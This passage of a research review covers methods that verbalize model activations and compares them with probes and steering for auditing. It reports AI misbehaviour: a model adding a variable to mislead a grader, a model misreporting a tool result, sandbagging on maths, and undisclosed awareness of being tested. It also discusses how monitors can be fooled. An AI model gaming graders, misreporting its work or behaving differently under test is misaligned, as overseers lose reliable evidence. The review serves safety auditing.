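SAE features suit the method better, because their encoder directions define when they fire. If w is the encoder direction and b the bias, the feature's activation is

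z = ReLU(‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos(w, h) + b)

A higher cosine similarity therefore raises the activation, unless the length of h falls. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested 512 features from a dictionary that the MAEM had not been trained on. A single generated text activated the feature 83 per cent of the time, and at least one of eight texts did so 89 per cent of the time. In 31 per cent of cases, the best of the eight texts activated the feature more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens.

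The generated texts activated the features more strongly than corpus passages did, but the labels written from them were accurate but too narrow. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote one label for each feature from the 16 strongest of 64 generated texts and another from the 16 strongest corpus passages. In detection on new corpus text, the judge accepted 38 per cent of activating texts when using labels from generated texts and 71 per cent when using labels from corpus passages. It rejected 99 per cent of non-activating texts with the labels from generated texts and 91 per cent with the labels from corpus passages.

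One feature fires on reports of scientific findings. Nearly all of the strongest MAEM texts said that an analysis had identified dozens of known compounds, and the label based on them described only that. The corpus passages also covered genes, diseases and a cancer drug, so the label based on them described research findings in general.

The test favours the corpus labels somewhat, because the test passages are also corpus text and the labelling model saw about twice as much text from the corpus as from the MAEM. But the problem also shows up when the texts are compared directly. De Schamphelaere and colleagues estimated the number of distinct texts in a set of eight, from 1 if all are the same to 8 if they have nothing in common. The median was 2.0 for the autoencoder's texts, 2.2 for the MAEM's, 2.9 for corpus passages and 3.4 for examples that a language model wrote after seeing 16 corpus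 passages. Labels written from the autoencoder's output did about as badly as the MAEM's.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to the objective, which rewards only the single best-aligned text, not variety. Choosing the 16 most varied of the 64 texts raised the acceptance rate only to 40 per cent, so most of the missing variety was not in the 64 texts at all. *MAEMM*, the code repository for an earlier version of the method, includes a reward for texts that activate the direction in different ways. It removes the part of each text's activation that points along the target direction and gives a bonus if the remainders differ. This increased diversity by about 11 per cent and lowered the cosine similarity by about 2 per cent. The bonus had to exclude text that failed a fluency check, because the reader could otherwise earn it with garbled output. It is unknown whether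 the extra variety would improve labels.

### Features that the examples fail to activate

For 6.5 per cent of the 512 features, none of the 64 texts activated the feature. Most failures involved features that rarely activate in the corpus. For the rarest quarter of features, at least one of eight texts activated the feature 62 per cent of the time, compared with 97 or 98 per cent for the other three quarters.

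The MAEM's failure rate also varied with the kind of feature. In a larger sample of about 2,000 features, it failed on only 1.6 per cent of those about a topic and 4.5 per cent of those about a word. It failed on 25 per cent of features tied to lists and tables, 34 per cent of those that respond to copied text and 38 per cent of those tied to a template. These last three kinds depend on where a token stands in a larger structure. For example, a feature might fire on a line break only between the rows of a table, so a line break outside a table would not activate it.

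Text that activates these features does exist. The features that the MAEM missed in the larger sample fired a median of 2,760 times in a corpus of 61 million tokens. A language model that was shown 16 of each feature's corpus passages, but not its direction, activated 84.5 per cent of the rarest features with eight texts, while the MAEM activated 62.4 per cent.

Further training on the missed features did not help. After supervised training on passages that activate them, the MAEM could activate 26 features it had missed before, but could no longer activate 304 that it previously could. In another attempt, it got slightly worse even on the 195 features it was trained on.

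De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that a single direction may convey that a feature responds to a repeated phrase or a table cell without conveying which surroundings make it fire. If so, readers that write descriptions should fail on the same features, because they receive the same vector. The results from the language model that worked from corpus passages only partly support the conjecture. They show that the features can be expressed in text, but not that their directions lack the necessary information. The retraining could also have failed because the training method was poor, given how much it damaged the MAEM's existing abilities. Nobody has yet tested whether autoencoders and activation oracles fail on these features too.

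## When a fluent description does not come from the direction

A reader produces fluent text whatever vector it receives, so a description that isn't based on the vector can look just like one that is. Its content may come instead from the reader's habits of phrasing, its general knowledge, the text that produced the activation, wrong training labels, or a training reward that can be high for false statements.

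### Habits of phrasing and wrong labels

Habits are the easiest source to detect because they appear even when there is nothing to describe. Pepper and colleagues' map returned the composer of *Eugene Onegin* for a zero vector, and three quarters of Qwen3-235B's wrong guesses about injected concepts were "apple". A user can count how often a phrase appears in descriptions of unrelated directions. If it appears for most of them, it is weak evidence about any one direction, though it may still be true of some.

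Counting phrases does not reveal wrong labels. If a labelling pipeline makes the same mistake about a whole family of features, a reader trained on its labels will repeat the mistake on new features, which will increase its agreement with held-out labels from that pipeline. Reconstruction training also did not correct the autoencoder that had started from false descriptions. Feedback from the subject model, as in *SAEExplainer*, corrects only errors that affect firing.

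### Does the reader describe the model or its input?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. A reader that only repeats the input or adds its own prior knowledge provides no privileged information.

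In one test taken from earlier work, the subject model processes a text about, say, the United States, and the reader has to name the country's currency from the subject model's activations. A Llama-3.1-8B reader trained on the *LatentQA* data averaged 64 per cent over six such relations, and Patchscopes averaged 38 per cent. The same Llama model also scored 64 per cent when given the text and the question but no activations. Ministral-8B scored higher with the text and question alone than with either method.

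Next, they trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama given only the rebuilt text did at least as well as the trained reader on four of the six relations. This shows that recovering the input is enough to pass the test, but it doesn't show that the trained reader works this way.

Li and colleagues tested whether the reader relies on the subject model's knowledge or its own by fine-tuning subject models on biographies of invented people. When the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, the trained reader named the right country 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3 per cent, and the reader's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the subject model had learned. When both the names and the attributes were made up, the reader and Patchscopes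 scored zero on all six attributes.

They also reversed the set-up by teaching the made-up facts to the reader instead of the subject model. The reader still gave the expected answer in 12 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten values, so some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but none can have come from the subject model.

Later results weaken the objection but don't remove it. Activation oracles, which had much broader training, recovered a small share of the facts about invented people from fine-tuned models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They worded each question in 32 ways. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read an autoencoder's descriptions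 of Qwen's own activations than when it read the document itself.

The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen could not produce from the text. That information may not have come only from Qwen's activations, because the autoencoder began its training on lists written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and may have learned from them to draw such inferences. The documents also contained the information, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text.

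### What carries over to bare directions

A bare direction has no input text, so the results on text-only answers and rebuilt inputs do not apply to it. A reader that correctly names the concept behind an SAE decoder direction cannot have done so by recovering a prompt. Differences between two models' activations are an intermediate case, because they come from real prompts and may retain some of the prompts' content.

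The finding about the reader's own knowledge probably does apply to steering vectors and features, although Li and colleagues tested only activations from text. Suppose a feature fires on the surname "Tesla" and a reader describes it as "the inventor who championed alternating current". The reader may have decoded only the name from the direction and added the rest from its own training, even though the feature fires just as strongly on the car company. The risk is greater when the reader's training covered facts that the subject model's did not, which may be the case if the reader is newer or has had extra fine-tuning.

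### Which details are false

Researchers can check each claim in an activation's description against the text that produced the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions from their Opus 4.6 autoencoder into claims and compare them with the text. Claims about the theme were right far more often than claims about details, and false claims were usually still related to the subject. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

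An example from Bazzani and Mossing shows the same pattern. The text announces a Korean-language event whose winner will receive Cornell gift cards. Their autoencoder produced a description that had the right theme but named the wrong institutions, with a Berkeley student organisation giving a presentation to promote a Korean club at Loyola Chicago.

One reason is that the activation may barely encode the details. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained probes on activations of Qwen2.5-7B and found that they recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general topic. A reader that has learned to write specific descriptions has to get the missing details from another source.

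Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared descriptions across the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. This may be because the theme persists in the activations from one token to the next, so the reader finds it each time, whereas an invented name recurs only if the reader invents the same one again. Checking for repetition therefore filters out random errors, but not errors from habits or stereotypes, which also recur. A bare direction has no neighbouring tokens, so a user has to compare several descriptions sampled from the same vector, which is a weaker check.

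Estimates of the error rate depend heavily on the method. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims made by four public autoencoders. This count is strict because it would include correct claims about things the model represents but the text does not say. A judge using the same descriptions could still pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

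The two groups found different trends in false claims during training. The rate stayed roughly flat for the Claude autoencoders, but when Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models, errors and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Both groups measured claims about the text, so their results don't show how often a claim about the model, such as "the model suspects a test", is wrong.

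### A scorer that false claims can satisfy

On average, deleting a true claim from a description hurts an autoencoder's reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the difference too noisy to be a reliable test of any single claim.

Dingeto tested this on the public Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder by replacing one claim at a time with a false one. The replacement made reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because a control recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

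*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a draft paper on a single autoencoder, reports a similar contrast. The reconstructor ranked the right description above one of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed only by one false claim, the reconstructor ranked the right description higher in 60.2 per cent of 35 cases, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so this result may be due to chance. The "right" description was the autoencoder's own and may itself have contained false details, which could have made the comparison less clear.

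The reader and the reconstructor can also develop a private code. In all five of Dingeto's standard runs on synthetic texts, the reconstructor came to rely on false statements. When he substituted an independently trained reconstructor, the true statements still affected the reconstruction, but the false ones mostly did not. The released autoencoders show little sign of such codes. When Denamganaï had an outside model reword the descriptions, reconstruction worsened by only 2.1 per cent of the gap between using the original description and using another activation's.

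Deliberate manipulation is easier. Dingeto optimised the wording of false descriptions for a high reconstruction score, which removed about 87 per cent of the penalty for being false. He proposes training the subject model so that a probe can still read chosen facts. With this training, the probe ranked true claims above the manipulated false ones 95 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent without it. But the method requires changing the subject model and covers only facts chosen in advance.

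Lek and colleagues change the reward instead. For vectors of length 1, the lowest average error the reconstructor can reach is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the mean of all activations that fit the description. Suppose the two-entry model has four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "the second entry is zero" rules out two of them, but the mean of the other two is still (0, 0), so the error stays at 2 and this true, useful statement earns nothing. In their variant, Flow-NLA, the second model also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise with the help of the description. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the description settles which one it was.

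Compared with their own standard autoencoders, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84 to 72 per cent on Qwen, from 78 to 61 on Gemma and from 81 to 73 on Apertus. The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions.

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly by having Claude Opus 4.8 check the autoencoder's claims against the text. When they used this reward throughout training, the autoencoder made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. They therefore trained it for 500 steps without the reward and then 50 with it, which made its claims about the text substantially more accurate with little added vagueness. But it also became worse at naming concepts injected as steering vectors, so rewarding accuracy about texts may make a reader less suitable for describing directions.

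### Separating the reading from the answer

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes AVPO, a method that uses two models. The first receives the activation at a text's last token and tries to reconstruct the text, without seeing any question. The second, which is not trained on activations, answers questions from this reconstruction alone. A user can read the reconstruction to check whether an answer has any basis in it.

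The first model learns by imitation and then by direct preference optimisation, the technique *SAEExplainer* uses. It writes eight reconstructions per activation, which receive the reward

R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

G and D measure whether a judge model can use the reconstruction to answer a question about the gist and a question about a detail, respectively. A is the F1 score between the names and numbers in the reconstruction and those in the source, so an invented name lowers it. On Llama-3.1-8B activations, the best version of AVPO scored 62.4 per cent across gist and detail questions, compared with 49.2 per cent for the best earlier method. The same judge model had also supplied the training reward, which may inflate AVPO's results.

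A test on 250 one-sentence clinical summaries, unlike anything in training, avoids this problem for names, ages and sex, which simple rules can check:

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Correct sex | Age within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | 8% | 87% | 100% | 32% |
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 99% | 33% |
| *LatentQA* reader | 9% | 90% | 100% | 39% |
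| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 96% | 49% |
| AVPO after four rounds | 3% | 10% | 70% | 27% |
| No information | 0% | 0% | 70% | 20% |

The separation into two steps is more likely than preference training to have caused the drop in invented names. A reader trained to answer questions nearly always gives a name when asked for one, whereas a reconstruction can leave it out. Preference training cannot explain the drop, because the rate was already 6 per cent before that training began. Preference training improved recovery of the gist, but it made accuracy on the patient's sex no better than guessing and raised the share of outputs consisting largely of repeated phrases from under 1 to 28 per cent.

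AVPO aims to recover the input, so it does not resolve the objection about privileged information. It also cannot be trained on bare directions, which have no input to recover. Its separation of describing from answering would still transfer, because a user can ask for one open description of a direction and have another model answer questions from it.

### Introspection or a shared space

Singh and colleagues set two conditions that a model's description of a vector injected into it must meet to count as introspection. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain, and it must come from a representation about the model's own representations, rather than from ordinary processing of them. Concept injection meets the first condition by design. Accuracy cannot establish the second, because a simple rule that flags tampering whenever an activation exceeds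 a certain length could also detect injections reliably.

Lindsey's experiment compared trials with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. A model that detects interference with its activations should distinguish these trials from injections, while one that responds to anything unusual would report an injection in both cases. Four open models often reported an injection when there was only a prompt, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. The dispute is also partly about the term "introspective awareness", which Lindsey defines by what a model can do, without claiming the stronger kind.

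In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues re-examined studies in which models learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input embeddings did as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues instead derived the labels from an arbitrary direction, by training a probe on randomly shuffled labels, the models' accuracy fell to about the level they would reach by always giving the most common label. This suggests that models can report a position along a direction when that position follows from the meaning of the text, but have no general ability to inspect their activations.

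A shared representation space is enough to explain the results for descriptions of SAE features. Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as the newer model did, and it cannot have been introspecting on another model. The describing model may process the vector much as it would process a word. Macar and colleagues found separate mechanisms for detecting and naming injections, which is a first step towards evidence that the model does more than this. Either way, a first-person description deserves no more trust than one from a different model.

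### Controls

Most of these controls need only a few extra runs of the reader:

- Run the same prompt with no injection, and with a zero vector if the reader uses a trained map. Treat any phrase that also appears in these outputs as a habit.
- Inject random vectors of the same length as the real one, as Ferrando and colleagues did with vision features. If descriptions of random vectors score about as well as those of the real direction, the descriptions do not depend on it. Shuffling the entries of the real vector works in much the same way.
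- Shuffle the pairing, so that each description is scored against another direction, preferably a closely related one. Lek and colleagues use pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", which a description of the topic alone cannot tell apart.
- Try the reader on steering vectors with known content. Bazzani and Mossing used 58 concepts and first checked that each vector worked. They dropped "xylophones" because that vector did not make Qwen talk about xylophones, so a failure to name it would not have been the reader's fault.
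- Draw several samples at several strengths, and keep the claims that recur with the real vector but not with the controls.
- Steer the subject model with the direction, and with a random vector of equal length for comparison. Then have a judge choose between the description and a rival that differs in one claim. A correct choice supports only that claim, so each important claim needs its own rival.

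## What a description adds to probes and steering

A probe indicates whether a property that someone chose beforehand is present in an activation. Steering shows how a direction changes the model's output, and a description suggests what a direction represents when nobody has named it.

A linear probe consists of a direction w and an offset b, and its score for an activation h is

p = σ(w · h + b)

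where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To train it, a researcher collects activations from texts with the property and texts without it, then adjusts w and b until p is high for the first group and low for the second. If w = (0, 1) and b = −1 in the two-entry model, the activation (5, 3) scores 0.88 and (5, 0.5) scores 0.38. An SAE encoder computes nearly the same sum for each feature, except that nobody chose the features in advance.

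A probe's score makes it useful for monitoring. An engineer can set a threshold at which the probe flags, say, 1 per cent of harmless texts, and then measure how many harmful ones it catches. But a probe for deception won't detect flattery, and engineers can only train probes for properties they have already thought of.

A prose description gives no score to threshold, so researchers who want a number from a reader ask it a closed question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes how to do this with an activation oracle. The researchers ask whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and the score is the oracle's logit for "evaluation" minus its logit for "deployment". Because the oracle may favour whichever option comes last, they ask again with the options swapped and average the two scores. If the score were 2.0 in one order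 and −0.6 in the other, the average would be 0.7, and word order would be affecting the answer more than the activation. Used this way, the reader works like a probe that needs no examples of the new property, but its answers can no longer reveal properties that nobody asked about.

### Two-hop questions

Pepper and colleagues compared descriptions with probes on questions with an unstated middle step. Given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama-3.1-8B answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. The task is to find Plato in the activations.

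They kept only questions that the model could answer immediately and whose middle entity it could name when asked directly. This left 5,546 questions, 12 per cent of the original dataset, from which they sampled 500. For each question, they took activations from 32 layers and 20 token positions, passed them through their trained map and had the model write ten descriptions of each. They counted a question as solved if any of its 6,400 descriptions contained the entity's name or an alias.

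For each layer, they trained an unusual kind of probe, a linear map from activations to text embeddings. The loss rewarded outputs that were closer to the right embedding than to wrong ones. They then used the probes to pick an entity from a fixed set.

| Method | Best single layer | All layers and positions |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, map trained on Wikipedia topics | 73.0% | 91.0% |
| Linear probes | 67.0% | 85.6% |
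| Descriptions, map trained on SAE labels | not given | 66.4% |
| Descriptions, no training | not given | 56.4% |

The descriptions lead the probes by 27 questions out of 500 when all layers and positions are included. This lead depends on the map's training data, since the map trained on SAE labels did far worse than the probes. Its descriptions often just named the current token, probably because many SAE features stand for single tokens.

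The scoring also has no penalty for wrong names. On questions that both the topic map and the untrained method solved, only 4.3 per cent of the topic map's descriptions named the entity. Someone who didn't already know that the answer was Plato would have to work it out from 6,400 descriptions, of which about 270 name him.

The reader may also have inferred some answers. For example, it could decode only the title *The Republic* from an activation and then infer the author. A linear map has much less capacity for such inferences, so the probes' 85.6 per cent is better evidence that the model represents the middle entity. Even the probes might sometimes have identified Plato from the book, because the embeddings of a book and its author tend to be close together.

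The experiment therefore shows that descriptions can compete with probes when the answer could be any of many entities. It doesn't show that they would beat a probe trained to detect one property. It also used activations rather than bare directions.

### Reading the output of a steered model

The simplest way to interpret a steering vector is to steer with it and read what the model writes. De Schamphelaere and colleagues included this method as a reference in their test, where a judge matches texts to one of ten candidates. They gave Qwen3.6-27B an empty prompt, added the vector at every position and sampled 64 texts. A strength of 1 means the added vector is as long as the median activation at that layer.

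| Source of the texts | Concepts, one text | Concepts, eight texts | Behaviours, eight texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 93.7% | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 90.4% | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Steered model, strength 0.5 | 55.4% | 75.1% | 64.7% |
| Steered model, strength 1 | 71.0% | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Steered model, strength 2 | 76.9% | 88.9% | 79.1% |

On concept vectors, the two readers beat the steered model by 7 to 10 points at strength 1. This somewhat overstates their lead, because De Schamphelaere and colleagues chose that strength to suit the behaviour vectors. At strength 2, the lead is only 4 to 7 points. On behaviour vectors, the readers have no clear advantage, since both readers' 95 per cent intervals include the steered model's 86.8 per cent.

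Reading the model's output probably works better on behaviour vectors because they were trained with preference optimisation to affect that output. A difference-of-means vector may not affect it strongly.

A reader has a larger advantage over steering when the user reads only one text per direction. The user also doesn't have to search for the right steering strength. At a strength of 0.25, about half of the steered texts were degenerate, for example too short or repetitive, and eight of them were enough to identify only 31 per cent of the concepts. Even at strength 1, a fifth of the texts for behaviour vectors were degenerate.

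However, an empty prompt is a hard test for steering. A vector that makes a model give in to pressure may have no visible effect until a user applies pressure. A description can lead a researcher to suspect this. Anyone who already suspects it can write a prompt that applies pressure, and would probably learn more from steering than these figures suggest.

Plain instructions may control a model better than steering does. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked three models which of two round objects was more like a third, either in size or in kind. Instructions in the prompt produced more accurate judgments than difference-of-means vectors, SAE features or vectors taken from worked examples of the task. Steering is still just as useful for testing a description, because an instruction doesn't test any particular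 direction.

### Where probes and plain text do better

A model that describes activations can miss information they contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies fine-tuned oracles that miss particular concepts. The subject models each had a secret word, such as "moon" or "leaf". Linear probes on the activations could still distinguish the models, even when the text was the same for all of them or was unrelated to the secret. A description that omits a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

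The probes had an easier task, though, because they only had to choose among five secret words and the original model. Each secret word belonged to one model, so a probe could succeed by recognising any trace of that model's fine-tuning, even one that did not represent the word. In some conditions the probes were almost perfect while the logit lens did not rank the secret word highly, as we would expect if the probes relied on such a trace.

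An oracle's reliability can also vary greatly between models. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage with probes, tests an activation oracle on eight models that denied having hidden goals, asking it whether the assistant had responded truthfully. With the threshold set separately for each model to allow 2 per cent false alarms, the oracle caught only 6 per cent of lies (18 of 282) by a model that underperformed at mathematics on purpose. On the other seven models, it caught between 13 and 99 per cent. Anyone using an oracle as a lie detector would need labelled lies from the model they are testing to know how reliable the oracle is on that model, and they could use those examples to train a probe.

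Plain text is a strong baseline for probes as well as for readers. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would decide to intervene in a situation. Before the model had reasoned about the situation, the probes did only modestly better than a simple classifier based on the words in the prompt. After the reasoning, they did substantially better, so by then the activations contained information about the decision that was not evident from the prompt.

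Denamganaï derives a general rule that access to activations can help only with claims the transcript doesn't settle. The rule holds for an ideal reader of the transcript, but real readers miss things. Qwen3-8B, for example, got less information about bloggers from their blogs than from an autoencoder's descriptions. Descriptions may therefore help a weak monitor even where a strong one would need only the transcript. Denamganaï has not yet tested the rule against a monitor that reads only the transcript.

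### What each method costs

A trained probe takes very little compute to run. An 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 16 billion operations per token, at two per parameter. A probe on its 4,096-entry residual stream adds about 8,000 operations, or one part in two million, so ten thousand probes would add about half a per cent.

Descriptions take far more computation per token of monitored text than probes do. Pepper and colleagues estimate that the 3.2 million descriptions in the two-hop experiment took about 12 hours on an A100 GPU, or 0.0135 seconds each. At the speed they measured, that is about 20 generated tokens per description. Writing a token takes about as much computation as processing one, so describing every token of a text once would multiply the computation needed to process the text by at least 20. With an autoencoder that writes 194 tokens per description, the factor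 would be nearly 200.

A bare direction needs describing only once, so compute matters much less. The MAEM generated 64 texts for a direction in 3.35 seconds on an H200 GPU. At that rate, a dictionary of 100,000 features would take about 93 GPU-hours. Searching a corpus of 10 million tokens took 6.3 seconds per direction when 512 directions were processed together. Building an activating text by repeatedly swapping tokens took 274.5 seconds. Steering should take about as much compute as the MAEM for the same number and length of texts, since both sample from a 27-billion-parameter model.

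Steering requires no training once the vector exists, whereas a map like that of Pepper and colleagues takes four to six hours to train on one A100 for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Once trained, the map works for any number of directions. A probe is quick to fit but needs labelled examples for every new property, and collecting them can cost more than the computation.

### From a description to a monitor

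It therefore makes sense to describe a direction once, check the description by steering, and then use a probe for continuous monitoring. No published study seems to have done all three with a single direction, so the example below is partly invented. The vector and its descriptions come from De Schamphelaere and colleagues, who trained it to make the model more inclined to remove safety precautions in order to be more helpful. Suppose an auditor has found this vector unlabelled.

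The auditor first uses several methods to describe the vector. The MAEM returns the text about Nikola Tesla and the limits on machines. The autoencoder describes an article on optimisation theory with arguments about maximising human happiness and freedom. The J-lens returns "freedom", "restrictions" and "efficiency", among other words. None of these descriptions mentions AI or safety precautions. Given a list of candidates, the judge identified the vector as reliably from the autoencoder's texts as from the MAEM's, but it took a summary of the J-lens tokens to mean support for oversight, the opposite behaviour.

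The auditor then turns the descriptions into hypotheses that predict different effects on two prompts:

| Hypothesis | Prompt asking for a delivery route | Prompt asking whether to skip a safety check that delays medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The vector opposes restrictions that prevent good outcomes | No change | More willing to skip it |
| The vector favours efficiency in general | More emphasis on speed | More willing to skip it |
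| The vector supports restrictions | No change | Less willing to skip it |

The autoencoder's reconstruction error would not be enough to tell whether a claim in a description is true. In Denamganaï's experiment, changing one claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", increased the error by only 0.06 degrees on average, while light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

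The auditor steers the model with the vector, its negative and a random vector of the same length, using many prompts of both kinds and several strengths. A judge rates the answers without knowing which vector produced them. Suppose the unsteered model recommends skipping the check in 10 per cent of answers. This rises to 60 per cent with the vector and stays near 10 with the random vector, and the delivery routes don't change. These results support the first hypothesis, but only for situations like those in the prompts.

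The steering vector may be a poor detector, because a direction that causes a behaviour is not necessarily active when the behaviour occurs naturally. The auditor therefore trains a new probe to distinguish replies in which the model argues for dropping a safeguard from replies that discuss the same safeguards without arguing for dropping them. If the second group were about unrelated subjects, the probe might learn to detect any mention of safety. The auditor chooses the layer using only the training data, as in *Why2Speak*, because picking the layer with the best test score would make the probe look better than it is. The auditor also compares the probe with a classifier that uses only the text, to check whether the probe is needed.

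Suppose the behaviour occurs in 100 of a million replies, and the probe catches 80 per cent of these while flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 80 real cases and raises about 10,000 false alarms. At the speed of Pepper and colleagues' reader, describing one activation from each flagged reply would take a little over two minutes, whereas describing every token of all million replies would take about 1,100 GPU-hours at an average of 300 tokens per reply. The auditor might learn from the descriptions that many of the false alarms come from fiction or quoted arguments, and could then add such replies to the probe's training data as examples without the behaviour.

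## Use in auditing and monitoring models

Before a developer releases a model, auditors look for unintended behaviour, such as deceiving users or cheating on tasks. Most of their evidence is text, including the reasoning that many models write before they answer. That reasoning can omit factors that affect the answer, and in September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable. This is one reason for auditors to seek evidence from inside the model as well.

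A description of a model's internal state gives an auditor something specific to investigate. In one training task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True", without explaining why in its written output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoder's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader. This added a possible motive for behavior already visible in the transcript. The researchers followed this up with the simpler experiment on odd and even numbers.

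### Tracing a fault to its cause

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One such prompt came from someone drinking vodka at night while their mother slept in the next room. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that a description mentioned Russian at the word "next", before "vodka" had appeared. An SAE feature for Russia began to fire at the same word. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". (The card calls the reader an activation oracle, but it wrote free descriptions and did not answer questions.)

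Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted the languages named in the descriptions for five transcripts, each of which switched to a different language. The descriptions named the right language long before the model wrote in it and hardly ever named the others, so a general habit of naming certain languages cannot explain the result. Because the mentions came so early, the researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples. Retraining without them would be a stricter test of the explanation, but the descriptions had already helped the researchers decide where to look.

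In another case, the auditors gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model claimed that the tool had returned 491. SAE features related to deception fired, and a description taken just after the answer included the phrase "a deceptive response". This did not explain why the model had misreported the result, so the auditors computed an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output. The graph suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result had outweighed the tool's.

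The references to deception appeared only at tokens after the model had written the wrong report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An auditor who pooled the descriptions from the whole transcript could not have made this distinction. The behaviour needed correcting either way, because the user received a false report, but a planned deception would have called for a much wider investigation.

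### Unstated suspicion of being tested

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can detect the test. Apollo Research, an outside tester, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because early versions so often generated text about being evaluated. A model may also detect a test without generating any text about it.

To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the autoencoder describe the activation at each. A grading model flagged the transcript if at least one description indicated awareness of an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97 per cent. The criterion was fairly loose, since "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness. A model could recognise the style of a benchmark without considering that someone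 might be testing it.

The flagged share exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports shares of 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions while coding. The share was below 1 per cent for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

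Nobody can look up what a model believes about its situation, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should:

- They compared tests with real use. Only 2 of 50 real coding sessions were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations.
- They steered the model with the difference between a prompt about being tested and a matched control. Adding this vector raised the flagged share on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share.
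- They rewrote test prompts to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone with results from their own laboratory. The flagged share fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were within the noise.

These checks support using the measure to compare tests. They are weaker evidence about what the model believes, because steering puts the concept of testing into the activations, and any reader that can name injected concepts should find it there. Rewriting a prompt also changes its text, and the reader may recover some of that text from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not claim that a figure of 20 per cent means the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. A developer can use the figures to decide which tests to make more realistic first, but not to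 correct a test's result.

Anthropic used steering to investigate whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In its automated audits of Opus 4.6, it subtracted four vectors related to evaluation awareness. Subtracting one of them, made by contrasting an AI "undergoing testing" with one having a conversation, reduced mentions of testing and moderately increased misbehaviour. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator. The other vectors and random controls had much smaller effects. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero with all the vectors.

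Anthropic sees two explanations for the increase. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more often in deployment than its test results suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would also check real requests, and steering removed a useful safeguard. The experiment does not distinguish between them.

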